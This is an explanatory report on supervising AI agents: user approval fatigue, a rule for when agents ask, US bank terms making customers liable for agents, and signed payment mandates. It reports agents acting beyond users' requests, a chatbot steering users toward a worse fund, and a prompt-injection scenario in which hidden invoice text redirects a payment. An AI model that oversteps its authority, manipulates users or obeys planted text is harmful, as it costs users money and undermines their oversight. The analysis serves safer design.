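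Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports that users approve 97% of the agent's requests to carry out a single action. Most commands are harmless, so this does not necessarily mean users are careless. To test attention, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work with the agent and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

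The testers were not working on their own projects and had less to lose than a real user. Anthropic also had an interest in the result because it was arguing for replacing most approvals with an automated check. The fall from 17% to 5% is consistent with approval fatigue, although general tiredness late in a session could also cause it. Neither explains why five in six testers approved the dangerous command near the start.

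Studies of real work have similar findings. Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar requests and sometimes skipping review under time pressure. The paper warns designers not to treat repeated approval as evidence that the user wants the same decision automated. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) found that people who review AI-written code approved more of it over time while commenting 28% less. Growing trust could explain some of this, but a reviewer who merely trusted the agent more would have less reason to stop inspecting its work. Many people turn off approval requests altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that in 80 of them the user had let the agent act without approvals. In 31 reports, the request showed a command but not what it would do to the files.

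Most of this evidence concerns programmers, but in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested 113 people with no professional software background. They supervised a simulated day in which an agent attempted 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. One group approved or refused every action. Another had a model review them. The third wrote rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

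The rules reduced the average number of requests from 18 to 10.9 but protected users least. The group that wrote them blocked 20 percentage points less of the overreach than the group that checked every action. People had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed the decision, and then said yes when asked. Users had approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead in this group.

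Fatigue is a poor explanation for that difference, because the people who wrote rules saw fewer requests than those who checked everything. They may have assumed that their rules had already filtered out the bad actions, but Yan compared whole designs and cannot say which feature caused the harm. The result does count against the popular compromise of setting many actions to "ask", which looks cautious but protects users only to the extent that they read the requests carefully.

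### Money decisions and the wish to hand over responsibility

People may delegate a decision partly to avoid responsibility for it. Hüholt and Szech (2026) tested this with a real donation choice modelled on the trolley problem, in which saving several people means sacrificing one. They found higher rates of delegation to AI whether they framed the decision positively or negatively.

Other people may not accept this transfer of responsibility. In *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025), observers judging people who had followed selfish advice shifted slightly less responsibility to an AI adviser (a score of 35.74) than to a human one (37.79). The gap is tiny, and the experiment concerned advice rather than action, but it provides no evidence that blaming an AI's advice works better as an excuse than blaming a person's.

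An AI agent may talk users into bad investments. In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026) asked people to choose between two fictional index funds, one of which was better in every respect. A chatbot that promoted the better fund raised the share of correct choices by over 20 percentage points, and one that promoted the worse fund lowered it by almost 30. The effect was just as strong when participants learned that the chatbot came from a bank with an interest in the outcome. The experiment had 3,700 participants, according to the University of Bayreuth's *How AI Influences Financial Decisions* (2026). They all made the final choice themselves, as a user does at a confirmation step. If an agent argues for its own proposal, the user's approval is therefore weak evidence that the proposal is good.

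The chatbot was more persuasive than human advisers who stood to gain from their advice. But *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (2025), a field experiment at a large European savings bank, found that customers followed investment advice more when a human banker had the final say over it than when it came from an AI alone. One possible explanation for the difference is that a chatbot that can answer every objection persuades better than a finished recommendation, but neither experiment tested this.

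*From Information to Delegation* (2026) found that consumers in two countries mainly use AI to inform and shape their financial decisions. They rarely let AI carry them out, and when they do, it is mostly for budgeting and tracking. Wheeler's respondents wanted to delegate far more. This difference may exist partly because most chatbots cannot move money.

### A rule for when an agent should ask

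An agent that never asks will sometimes send the wrong email, and one that always asks will train its user to stop reading. Pochampally and colleagues cite Eric Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999) for the idea that software should weigh the expected cost of acting against that of deferring to the user. A simple version needs five quantities:

- p, the chance that the action is unwanted
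- L, the loss if it is
- r, the share of that loss the user can recover
- q, the chance that the user catches the error when asked
- c, the cost of the interruption

If the agent acts without asking, the expected loss is p(1 − r)L. If it asks, the user catches a share q of the errors, so the expected loss falls to p(1 − r)L(1 − q), but the user also pays c every time. The difference between the two losses is p(1 − r)Lq, and the agent should ask when

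p(1 − r)Lq > c

This is Learned Hand's negligence test, adjusted for losses the user can recover and for users who do not read carefully. The figures below are illustrative.

| Action | p | L | r | q | Loss avoided by asking | c | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy a non-refundable flight | 0.02 | $900 | 0 | 0.6 | $10.80 | $0.50 | Ask |
| Move a flexible meeting | 0.05 | $20 | 0.9 | 0.6 | $0.06 | $0.50 | Act, then report |

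The agent should move the meeting without asking, even though it is more likely to be wrong about the meeting. The 50 cents covers both tapping a button, which takes a few seconds, and returning to whatever the request interrupted.

Yan's participants achieved a q of about 0.6 when they checked every action. If q is only 0.136, as it was among Anthropic's testers, asking about the flight avoids $2.45 of expected loss and is still worthwhile. For a non-refundable $100 train ticket with the same p, asking avoids $1.20 of expected loss when q is 0.6 but only 27 cents when q is 0.136, which is less than the request costs.

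Designers can change these quantities as well as measure them. A request that shows what a command will do should raise q. Delaying a cancellation by a day raises r if the user notices in time. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that requests should show whether the user could undo the action and give stronger warnings when recovery is difficult.

The rule so far treats each request as having no effect on later ones. If q instead starts at 0.6 and falls by 0.01 with every request, an agent that asks about 30 flexible meetings before it reaches the flight brings q down to 0.3. The flight request then avoids $5.40 of expected loss instead of $10.80. The 30 earlier requests cost $15 in interruptions and $5.40 in reduced protection on the flight, and together they avoided about $1.37 of expected loss.

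To allow for this, let d be the fall in q that each request causes, and let S be the sum of p(1 − r)L over all the requests still to come. The agent should then ask when

p(1 − r)Lq > c + dS

If only the flight is still to come, S is $18 and dS is 18 cents. A question that would avoid 60 cents of loss is worth asking under the simple rule but not under this one, because its full cost is now 68 cents. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) reached a similar result in a simulation where a reviewer becomes less reliable as requests accumulate. Asking about everything let through more harm than asking selectively. The simulation assumes this fatigue rather than measuring it, so Anthropic's testers are better evidence that people do tire.

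An agent can also save users' attention by combining small questions into one plan. Claude Code users reject 39% of its plans, compared with 3% of its single requests. Part of this gap exists because a plan gives people more to disagree with, not because they review it more carefully, but the higher rejection rate still suggests that they read plans.

### Where the rule fails

The rule leaves out the students' wish to see their email before it was sent. Nearly all of them wanted this, even though most thought the email adequate and it went to a test account, so p and L were both small. When a message goes out in the user's own name, final approval may be worth more than 50 cents to them whatever the risk of error. That value could be added to the left-hand side, but it differs between people and probably shrinks as they approve more emails.

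The rule also compares only asking and acting unasked. Even if the agent asks first, the expected loss on the flight is $7.20, because the user misses 40% of the errors. If delegating the booking saves less than that loss plus the cost of the interruption, the user is better off booking the flight personally. Where users are bad at spotting errors, as with many drugs, someone better qualified can check instead, which is the idea behind physician review in Utah's trial of AI prescription renewals.

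It is hard to put a dollar value on harm to health. Suppose there was a 1% chance that the agent was wrong to move Ana's neurology appointment. With r at 0 and q at 0.6, asking her avoids an expected loss of 30 cents if ten more weeks on her old dose count as a $50 loss, and $30 if they count as a $5,000 loss. Because the decision depends on a number that nobody can defend, it is more sensible to require approval for every such change than to let the agent calculate.

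Losses to other people cause a different problem. An agent that counts only its user's losses has no reason to ask before removing a stranger from a gym's waiting list. Adding the stranger's loss to L would make the agent ask, but the user who answers is the one who gains the place. The user may see what is wrong and approve it anyway, so q is close to zero. Prohibiting the agent from removing strangers from the list would protect them better than having it ask the user.

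Finally, the agent may misjudge p. It normally estimates p with the same model that interpreted the request, so a confident misreading produces a low p when a question is most needed. Overconfidence is common: 13 of the 17 people Mittal and colleagues asked about it had encountered it in an agent. If the agent puts p for the flight at 0.0005 instead of 0.02, asking seems to avoid only 27 cents of loss, so the agent buys the ticket without asking. A designer can prevent this by basing p on records of past errors or by setting a minimum that the model cannot lower. With a minimum of 1%, q at 0.6 and c at 50 cents, the agent must ask before any action that could permanently lose the user more than about $83. Ordinary software outside the model can enforce that limit for purchases, where the price is known in advance.

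## US bank terms that make customers liable for their AI agents

A spending limit outside the model keeps an agent's mistakes small, but somebody still has to pay for them. In late 2026, several large US banks changed their terms to make customers pay. The change is smaller for personal accounts than the headlines suggest, because a federal rule that banks cannot override by contract settles most disputes over electronic transfers, and customers who shared a password already had little protection under it. The new terms matter more for business accounts and for attacks such as prompt injection, which Congress did not foresee when it passed the underlying law in 1978.

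### How the banks shut agents out

Meta launched a personal assistant called Muse in September 2026, and within weeks banks announced restrictions on such agents. On 14 October, Bank of America told CNBC that it was limiting agents' access to consumer deposits until it had worked out who is liable for payments that an AI authorises. Albu (2026), in *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts*, reports that JPMorgan Chase said on its third-quarter results call that it would block outside agents, warning that customers might face thousands of "rogue agents". The block will last until the bank has finished its own safeguards. Citi does not let outside agents log in or make transactions, although customers can still give some data-sharing services read-only access.

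Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* on 22 October that major banks had found agents operating inside customer accounts. Usually the customer had given the agent permission and a login, which breaks most banks' rule that customers must log in themselves. In other cases agents phoned a call centre or appeared to do things their users had not requested. Morgan Stanley had begun blocking outside agents too, but its spokesperson said it had not observed any "rogue AI agents accessing our platforms". Mills relies mostly on unnamed people and gives no figures for accounts affected or money lost. Her report is good evidence that banks are worried, but not of how often agents misbehave.

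PYMNTS's *Citi Cautions Customers Against Using Third-Party AI Agents* (2026) reported on November 20 that Citi had added a warning to its online user agreement. Wells Fargo's new terms took effect on November 24. By November 29, JPMorgan, Citi and Bank of America had all given customers similar warnings, according to Hindustan Times' *JPMorgan, Citi, Bank of America warn customers they could be liable* (2026). Colliander (2026), in the Swedish news report *Bankerna*, points out that several of the largest banks tightened their terms while building their own AI assistants.

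### What Wells Fargo's new terms require

Wells Fargo told customers that they did not need to do anything. *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* (2026) explains that anyone who keeps using online banking after 24 November is bound by the new agreement. Most customers probably accepted the terms without reading them.

According to the notice, the bank "may" treat requests from an outside AI tool as if they came from the customer. The new Section 15 is firmer, because under it an agent's instructions are "deemed to have been initiated and authorized directly by you", with no further check by the bank (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *Wells Fargo's New Rule*).

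Section 15 also makes the customer alone responsible for supervising the agent. The bank does "not monitor, screen, or review AI Agent activities", even when an agent acts on manipulated input, such as a prompt injection. The customer must watch the agent, keep it within its authority and make sure that its instructions are accurate. The customer must also revoke access in good time, keep evidence of this and produce it if the bank asks. The customer is responsible for everything the agent does until the bank hears that access has ended, even if the customer believes it already has.

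Wells Fargo can also require customers to register their agents, and can restrict or block them. Its definition of an AI agent includes software that acts only "non-autonomously", so a script that pays the rent on the first of each month could count. All the liability provisions apply "subject to applicable law or regulation", which is the most important qualification for personal account holders.

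Wells Fargo had a similar rule for people long before it wrote one for software. The May version of its *Online Access Agreement* (2026) lets an account holder appoint a delegate, such as a bookkeeper or an adult daughter. The delegate's transactions, "including those you did not want or intend", count as the account holder's own until the account holder has told the bank to remove the delegate and the bank has had a reasonable opportunity to act.

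Section 15 extends this rule to agents but leaves out the controls that make it tolerable for human delegates. A delegate signs in with a separate username and password. The account holder can let one delegate only view the account and let another make specified transactions, and the bank can remove either without locking the owner out. The owner can also sue a dishonest delegate, such as a bookkeeper. An AI agent normally uses the owner's login, so it can do whatever the owner can, and the bank's records show only the owner. Wells Fargo has the power to register agents. If it used that power to give each agent its own login and limits, customers would have the same controls over agents that they now have over delegates.

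Citi's terms go further on theft. The Korean news report *씨티은행, AI 에이전트가 해킹당해도 고객 책임…JP모건·PNC 이어 약관 고쳤다* (송, 2026) describes a November revision that treats everything an outside agent does as the customer's act and makes the customer bear the loss even if someone hacks the agent. Citi forbids agents to log in, but customers who let one in anyway are liable for the losses. The hacking clause is the hardest to reconcile with federal law, because one of the law's main purposes is to protect customers from people who use stolen logins. PNC and Citizens have also tightened their terms.

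### What federal law makes the bank pay

The Electronic Fund Transfer Act and Regulation E, the rule that implements it, cover most electronic transfers from personal accounts, including debit card payments and ordinary online transfers. If a transfer was unauthorised, the customer's share of the loss depends on how quickly they reported the problem, not on how careless they were. A customer who wrote their PIN on the card has the same protection as anyone else.

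| When the customer reports a stolen card or login | The most the customer can lose |
|---|---|
| Within two business days of learning of the theft | $50 |
| After that | $500 |
| More than 60 days after the bank sent a statement showing an unauthorised transfer | Up to $500, plus everything the thief takes after the 60 days and before the report |

To apply either of the two higher limits, the bank must show that an earlier report would have prevented the extra loss. Suppose a thief uses a stolen debit card to take $3,000. A customer who reports the theft within two business days loses $50. If the customer knows about the theft but waits a week to report it, and the thief takes the money on the fifth day, the customer loses $500. If the customer also ignores the bank statement, and the thief takes another $3,000 on the 70th day after the bank sent it, the customer loses all of the second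 $3,000.

The consumer's liability depends on whether the transfer was "unauthorised". Regulation E defines this as a transfer that a person other than the consumer initiates without actual authority and from which the consumer receives no benefit. But if the consumer "furnished" someone with the means of access, that person's transfers count as authorised until the consumer tells the bank otherwise. If Ben lends a neighbour his debit card to withdraw $40 and the neighbour takes $400, Ben bears the whole loss.

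Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), an alert by a US law firm, applies the exception to software. If a consumer gives an agent their login to make payments, the law presumes its transfers are authorised, even when the agent goes beyond what the consumer intended.

A customer could object that the exception does not apply because they never gave a person access. Regulation E defines a "person" as a natural person or an organisation, and an AI agent is neither. But the same definition applies to unauthorised transfers, which only a person other than the consumer can initiate. If the agent is not a person, the consumer probably initiated the transfer with a tool, as they do when they schedule a payment. If the company behind the agent is the relevant person, the consumer gave that company access and the exception applies. However, an agent such as OpenClaw can run on the user's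 own computer, with no company holding the login.

On either reading, the customer bears the loss when an agent makes a mistake. The customer has a better argument against bearing the loss when a third person, such as an attacker, arguably initiated the transfer.

The Act also bars any agreement that waives a consumer's rights under it, although most liability defaults can be changed by agreement. Wells Fargo therefore cannot make an unauthorised transfer authorised by "deeming" it so. If the customer furnished access and never withdrew it, the customer would bear the loss even without Section 15. For personal accounts, the clause adds little beyond the bank's preferred answer to the unsettled cases. It may still save the bank money, because a customer who reads that an agent is "AT YOUR OWN RISK" may never file a claim.

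The duty to keep evidence could be challenged on similar grounds. When a bank and a consumer go to court over whether a transfer was authorised, the Act requires the bank to prove that it was. Wells Fargo can ask for a customer's records while it investigates, but it should not be able to win a case merely because the customer has lost them.

### Credit cards and business accounts

Credit card rules use a different test. Under the Truth in Lending Act and Regulation Z, a payment is authorised if whoever made it had actual, implied or apparent authority. Mondaq's *Authorizing Agentic Payments*, a reprint of the Goodwin alert, calls this a broad standard that arguably covers an agent acting outside its instructions. A merchant who receives the right card details has little reason to doubt an agent's apparent authority.

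A court applied this test strictly to a human card user in *Towers World Airways v. PHH Aviation Systems* (1991). A company gave a pilot a fuel card for certain flights only, but he charged about $89,000 of fuel for other flights. The company had to pay because giving him the card made him appear authorised in the eyes of the fuel sellers. An AI agent that is given a card number for groceries and buys a television appears authorised in much the same way.

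Cardholders still have more ways to recover the money than people who pay by bank transfer. Their liability for unauthorised use never exceeds $50, and they can separately dispute a charge for goods that did not arrive. Davis Wright Tremaine's *The Next AI Frontier* (2025), a law firm's analysis, notes that the card networks also promise "zero liability" for unauthorised payments, subject to conditions. The bank that issued the card normally refunds the customer first. It can then recover the money from the merchant's side through a chargeback, unless there is sufficient evidence that the payment was properly authorised. Merchants do not yet have a reliable, accepted way to prove authorisation when an agent paid, and signed authorisation records are one proposed remedy.

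Business accounts have the least protection. Regulation E covers only accounts held mainly for personal, family or household purposes, and under Wells Fargo's agreement, as Faisal quotes it, the liability rules "do not apply to business accounts". Transfers between businesses mostly fall under Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law that the states have adopted. Broadly, the business bears the loss if the bank acted in good faith and followed a commercially reasonable security procedure the two had agreed on. An agent that enters the correct password and code satisfies that procedure.

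Goodwin considers it "largely settled" that users who hand over their credentials are liable for the resulting transactions, unless the bank knew that access had been revoked or broke its own security procedures. A self-employed roofer who lets an agent pay suppliers from a business account therefore takes a larger risk than a homeowner who lets an agent pay for roof repairs.

### One $3,000 transfer that goes wrong

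Suppose Ben has a personal account at Wells Fargo and has given his agent the username and password. He asks it to pay $3,000 to Mason Roofing by ordinary online transfer.

If the agent picks "J. Mason", a former flatmate, from Ben's list of saved payees, Ben almost certainly bears the loss and still owes the roofer $3,000. He gave the agent access and had not withdrawn it, and no attacker was involved. Wells Fargo might ask the receiving bank to return the money, and Ben can demand it from the flatmate, who has no right to keep a mistaken payment. Ben could also claim against the agent's provider, though most providers supply their agents "as-is".

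The outcome is much less certain if the agent reads a forged invoice in Ben's inbox in which hidden text replaces the roofer's account number with a fraudster's. Ben can argue that the fraudster is a person other than the consumer, had no authority, was given nothing by Ben and initiated the transfer by taking control of the agent, using the planted text like a stolen password. The official commentary on Regulation E partly supports him because it treats a transfer as unauthorised if the thief obtained the means of access by fraud.

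The bank can reply that this fraudster never obtained Ben's login. Ben had given it to the agent, and the fraudster only deceived the agent into using it. If a con artist had deceived Ben himself into sending the money, Regulation E would not normally treat the transfer as unauthorised, because Ben would have initiated it. It would be odd if he had more protection because he used an agent.

The bank's comparison is reasonable but incomplete. A deceived person has considered the payment and decided to make it, whereas Ben never saw the new account number. Ben's case is stronger if the planted text made the agent start a payment he had not requested than if it only changed the details of one he had. The bank will probably refuse a refund at first, citing Section 15, and a court could decide either way. If Ben won and had reported the transfer promptly, he would lose at most $50.

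Suppose that Ben stopped trusting the agent on Monday and it sent $3,000 to the wrong payee on Wednesday. If he told Wells Fargo on Monday that the agent was no longer authorised, the exception for furnished access ended then, and the bank very probably has to refund him. Under Regulation E, a consumer gives notice by taking reasonable steps to inform the bank, whether or not the right employee has seen the message. The bank could argue that it needed time to act, as its rule for human delegates allows, but two days should be long enough even if that argument is accepted.

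If Ben had only disconnected his account in the agent's own settings, the bank would not have known, and he would probably bear the loss. He would have a good claim against a provider that kept using his login after he withdrew it. Changing his password at the bank would usually have stopped the agent, but if the agent stayed logged in, a court would have to decide whether the change counts as notice to the bank that the agent has lost its authority. A written message to the bank avoids that dispute and provides the evidence that Section 15 requires.

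The table covers the same failures for other payment methods. Existing rules firmly support only its answers for simple mistakes and for transfers after clear notice.

| What went wrong | Personal account | Credit card | Business account |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent misread the payee | Ben, almost certainly | Probably the merchant that was paid by mistake, if Ben disputes a charge for work it never did | The business, almost certainly |
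| Planted text redirected the payment | Ben at first; a court could go either way | Probably the issuer or the merchant, though the authority test leaves room for doubt | Probably the business, if the bank followed the agreed security procedure |
| The agent paid after the customer had told the bank or issuer | The bank, very probably | The issuer or the merchant, very probably | Probably the bank, once it has had time to act |
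| The agent paid after the customer had changed only the agent's settings | Probably Ben | Unclear, since the agent may still have apparent authority | Probably the business |

### Why banks want the customer to pay

The banks' best argument is that they cannot tell a user, an agent and a thief apart, because all three enter the same password. One executive told Mills that the bank struggles to distinguish one agent from another and to establish whether an agent has the user's permission. If banks had to refund everyone who said "my agent did it", they would pay for honest mistakes, thefts and false claims without being able to separate them. The banks also did not choose the agent, test it or earn anything from it.

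But banks can reduce that ignorance. Wells Fargo already gives human delegates their own logins, and Mills notes that banks let budgeting programs such as Quicken read account data. If each agent had a separate login, a bank could see which transfers it made, cap them, and block the agent without blocking the customer. As with OpenClaw's default permissions, a few companies could take this precaution far more cheaply than millions of users could. A bank that never pays for an agent's mistakes has less reason to build separate logins for agents.

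If banks had to cover every loss, customers and providers would have less reason to choose careful agents, and banks would probably block all agents. Some banks are working towards a compromise. Mills reports that most banks have authorised read-only access or are moving towards it. Albu reports that Bank of America is working with providers so that customers can trace money an agent has moved. The bank also wants a human to approve any payment that leaves an account. Human approval would prevent some losses, but most of Anthropic's testers approved a dangerous command when an agent asked them to.

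Banks also have a commercial reason to keep agents away from transfers. The average US checking account pays 0.1% interest, while an agent could move idle cash into accounts that pay between 3.3% and 5%. On $20,000, that would raise annual interest from $20 to between $660 and $1,000. Albu cites a report in which the chief economist of Apollo, an investment firm, found that JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo hold $1.6 trillion in deposits that earn no interest. Paying 3% on them would cost the three banks $47 billion a year, nearly half their combined earnings. The economist also warned that a rapid outflow could affect more than profits, because banks use these cheap deposits to fund lending.

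Banks would have security reasons to fear outside agents even if every account paid 5% interest. However, both security and the wish to keep deposits would lead banks to let agents view money without letting them move it. How banks treat transfers to a customer's own verified savings account at another bank would help to separate the two motives. Such a transfer carries little risk of fraud, since the money stays in the customer's name, but it takes a deposit away from the bank. If banks can identify agents and still refuse them these transfers, security will be a poor explanation for the refusal.

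### The consumers' reply and California's inquiry

Consumer advocates' public demands have been modest. Civic Shout's *Tell Big Banks*, a petition to five banks, asks them to warn customers about the risks, require explicit approval before an agent moves money, and let customers revoke access immediately. It also calls for prompt investigations under clear procedures for resolving losses. It does not ask banks to refund every mistake an agent makes. Its strongest demand is probably immediate revocation, because under the new terms a customer who has tried to remove an agent can remain liable for it.

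Albu reports that regulators initially and privately welcomed the banks' October restrictions on agents, although officials thought the law might need to clarify how customers authorise agents and who is liable when something goes wrong. The terms that make customers liable for their agents have attracted more criticism than the restrictions on access. On 7 December, PYMNTS's *Regulators Take Closer Look at Banks’ Agentic AI Policies* (2026) described growing scrutiny of the liability terms. A day later, PYMNTS's *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers* (2026) reported that the state was examining whether major banks were unfairly shifting losses to customers who let agents into their accounts.

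California could argue that the terms mislead people about rights they still have under federal law. A customer who reads that every instruction from an agent counts as their own would not guess that the bank may owe them a refund once they have told it that they revoked the agent's authority. Wells Fargo can point to the words "subject to applicable law or regulation", but few customers know what that law is.

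The state also has limited power over the largest banks, which hold national charters and answer mainly to federal supervisors. In *Cuomo v. Clearing House Association* (2009), the US Supreme Court held that a state can sue a national bank to enforce valid state laws but cannot use its own administrative subpoenas to supervise the bank. Federal agencies have so far done little to fill the gap. *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026) reports that they left AI agents out of their guidance during the year, while state attorneys general urged Congress to do the opposite.

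### What nobody has decided

As of early December 2026, no court or regulator has decided whether someone who plants text for an agent to read "initiates" the transfer that follows, whether a customer revokes access by changing a password, or whether the new terms amount to a forbidden waiver. It is also unsettled whether a bank that recognises an agent and lets it continue should bear part of the loss. The banking industry knew of such problems before it changed its terms. The Consumer Bankers Association's *Agentic AI Payments*, which followed a symposium in the fall of 2025, includes a chapter on the coverage and gaps of existing law.

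The closest ruling involves a shopping agent. PYMNTS reports that in March 2026 a federal court issued a preliminary injunction against the AI company Perplexity's agent, which had been logging in to users' Amazon accounts at their request. The court reasoned that the users' permission was not enough without Amazon's. That reasoning supports a bank's right to block agents, but it does not determine who is liable when an agent gets in and moves money.

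Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom* reports that financial services lawyers expect agents to test the limits of consumer protection law and lead to litigation. Clear answers may still take years. Wells Fargo's May agreement sends most disputes to binding arbitration and bars class actions. A customer like Ben would usually have to argue over his $3,000 alone and in private, and a ruling in his favor would not bind any court.

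## Signed spending mandates and what agents buy within them

When Ben and his bank argue over a payment that his agent made, neither has a reliable record of what he asked for. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) reports that speakers discussed this problem in November at the annual conference of The Clearing House, a payments company owned by large banks. A bank may see that a shopping agent spent $199 at a shoe shop without seeing whether the customer authorised it to buy those shoes, cheaper ones or none at all.

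A mandate is a signed digital record of what a user authorised an agent to buy or pay. Ordinary software can check each purchase against the mandate and refuse any outside its limits. A purchase within the limits can still be a bad one, and experiments with shopping agents give some reason to worry about this.

### One purchase under Google's protocol

The most fully documented design is the Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, which Google announced in September 2025. It relies on digital signatures, which a signer creates with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm who signed a document and that nobody has changed it since. AP2 also uses hashes, which are short codes computed from a document's contents. If one character of the document changes, so does the hash.

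AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* gives an example in which an agent buys a pair of gold trainers while the user is away. The agent first drafts two mandates, called "open" because no specific basket exists yet. The open checkout mandate lists the acceptable shoe and the shop. The open payment mandate allows up to $200, payable only to that shop. Both contain the agent's public key and expire after an hour. The user sees the mandates on a "trusted surface", a screen that must work without a language model, and approves them with something like a fingerprint. The trusted surface then signs them.

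The user can now leave. The agent puts one pair at $199 in a basket, with standard shipping and 30-day returns, and the shop signs the basket. The agent then signs two "closed" mandates, which commit it to this purchase. The checkout mandate contains the basket, and the payment mandate lists the shop, the card and the $199. Both include the basket's hash, so nobody can attach the payment to a different basket. In the example, the agent signs the payment mandate 13 seconds after the open mandates were created, and the checkout mandate six seconds later.

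A wallet service checks the payment mandates and releases a token, a stand-in for the card number that works only for this purchase. The shop checks the checkout mandates and starts the payment, and its payment processor checks that the token belongs to the basket. Finally, the shop and the processor sign receipts.

| Record | Who signs it | Who checks it during the purchase |
|---|---|---|
| Open mandates (the user's limits) | The trusted surface, with the user's key or the agent provider's | The shop checks the checkout limits; the wallet, the processor and sometimes the card network check the payment limits |
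| Basket | The shop | The shop, which confirms that the mandate contains its latest version |
| Closed mandates (the actual purchase) | The agent, with the key named in the open mandates | The same parties as for the open mandates |
| Receipts | The shop and the payment processor | The agent receives both; the wallet and the network receive the payment receipt |

This only partly solves the problem the panel described. The bank that issued the card may receive the payment mandate, with the payee, the amount and the limits, but the shoes appear only in the checkout mandate, which stays with the shop and the agent. If the customer disputes the charge, somebody has to obtain the checkout mandate and match the hashes. The AP2 specification, *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, says an automated way to retrieve it would be very useful but does not define one.

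Another weakness, shown in the first row of the table, is that AP2 lets the agent's provider sign in place of the user. The key in the trainers example is labelled "agent-provider-key-1". This is easier to set up because the user needs no digital credential. But if the user later insists that the screen showed something else, the evidence comes from the company that made the agent.

### Where the schemes stand

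AP2 is still a draft. *Agents of Commerce* describes its original form, which had separate mandates for intent, cart and payment. In April 2026, Google's *We're donating Agent Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance* announced version 0.2, which added purchases in the user's absence, and the protocol's transfer to the alliance, the industry body known for passkeys. According to PYMNTS's *Google and Mastercard Contribute Agentic Commerce Standards to FIDO Alliance*, two of the alliance's working groups have taken up the subject, one dealing with how users delegate securely and the other with payments. AP2's published sample agents use mock payment companies, and the protocol so far concentrates on cards. Ordinary bank transfers, such as Ben's $3,000, are on the roadmap.

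Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, from October 2025, helps a shop tell a recognised shopping agent from any other bot. The agent signs its requests to the shop's website, and the shop checks the signature against a published key. PYMNTS's *Visa Uses Payment Credentials to Verify AI Agents* (2026) reports that Visa also has a wallet for agents, Visa CLI, and released a new version in November.

Mastercard also has a programme for approved agents, Agent Pay. Its more distinctive contribution is Verifiable Intent, a format for proving what the user approved, which it developed with Google and gave to the FIDO Alliance alongside AP2. Nishant Kaushik, the alliance's chief technology officer, says AP2 standardises how the parties define and communicate a user's consent, while Verifiable Intent standardises the evidence of that consent. Verifiable Intent can also work with protocols other than AP2.

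A shop needs to know both whether an agent is trustworthy and what limits its user set. Visa's signature identifies the agent but reveals little about those limits. A signed limit does not show that the agent is honest, and AP2 relies on other systems to identify trustworthy agents.

The networks are now trying to make their schemes compatible. *Payment giants battle the fear factor in agentic commerce* (Adams, 2026) reports that both are working with the payments company Ant International on a shared "know-your-agent" protocol. EMVCo, the technical body behind the standards for chip cards, has asked for comments on a draft framework for agents' card payments, which would let the parties to a payment see what the consumer authorised (PYMNTS, *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments*, 2026). Payment companies were already building products when Bank of America, Capital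 One and other large banks published their own principles in September (Pizzolato, *Are banks falling behind on agentic commerce standards?*, 2026). Until the schemes converge, a shop that uses one may not recognise a limit that a user set in another.

### A narrower authority for Ben's agent

Suppose that Ben's roofer accepts cards. Instead of giving his agent a bank login, Ben could sign the following record.

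| Field | Ben's entry | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Payee | Mason Roofing | A payment to J. Mason, the former flatmate |
| Ceiling | $3,000, one payment | An inflated bill or a second payment |
| Card | The one ending in 4242 | Use of his other accounts |
| Expiry | 6 p.m. on 18 December 2026 | A payment after Ben has hired somebody else |
| Agent | The public key of Ben's agent | Use of the record by a thief or another agent |
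| Passing on | Not allowed | A second agent receiving authority to pay |

The most that Ben can lose under this record is $3,000, whereas an agent with his login could empty the account. For repeated purchases, the most he can lose is the smaller of two amounts:

maximum loss = min(B, N × C)

where C is the ceiling for one purchase, N the number of purchases allowed and B the total budget. A mandate for twelve weekly grocery orders of up to $200 exposes $2,400, or $1,500 if Ben also sets a budget of that size. AP2 has fields for all three. A cruder version needs no protocol at all. Kiplinger's *Who Pays When AI Orders Something You Don't Want?* passes on a security executive's advice to give the agent a separate account with a small balance. That caps the total loss but lets the agent pay anybody.

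Spending limits work only if every program reads them the same way. AP2's documentation defines the price range in whole cents, but one of its examples gives the maximum as 100.50, and its budget example appears to be in dollars. A program that confused the two units would misread the limit by a factor of 100.

AP2 has no ready-made field for the last row of Ben's record. The key partly provides that protection, because only an agent with the matching secret key can complete the payment. But Ben's agent could still ask another agent what to buy and then sign whatever comes back. Ben's software could add a custom rule against this. The protocol treats an unknown rule as a failed one, so any shop whose software did not recognise the rule would have to refuse the payment. Refusing is safe, though it would leave the roofer unpaid.

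AP2 recommends that a mandate last only as long as the agent needs to finish the task. It also calls for the agent's own software to offer a way to manage active mandates, so a user who no longer trusts an agent may have to cancel its authority through that same agent or block the card. An early expiry limits the damage if the user does neither.

A named payee would also defeat some prompt injections. AP2's designers assume nobody can reliably prevent these attacks, so they treat every agent as a potential attacker. If the forged invoice reaches Ben's agent after he has signed, the fraudster's details do not match the mandate and the payment fails. If the agent reads the invoice before it drafts the mandate, it could put the fraudster's name in the document Ben signs, which may be worse than having no mandate.

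### When one agent hands work to another

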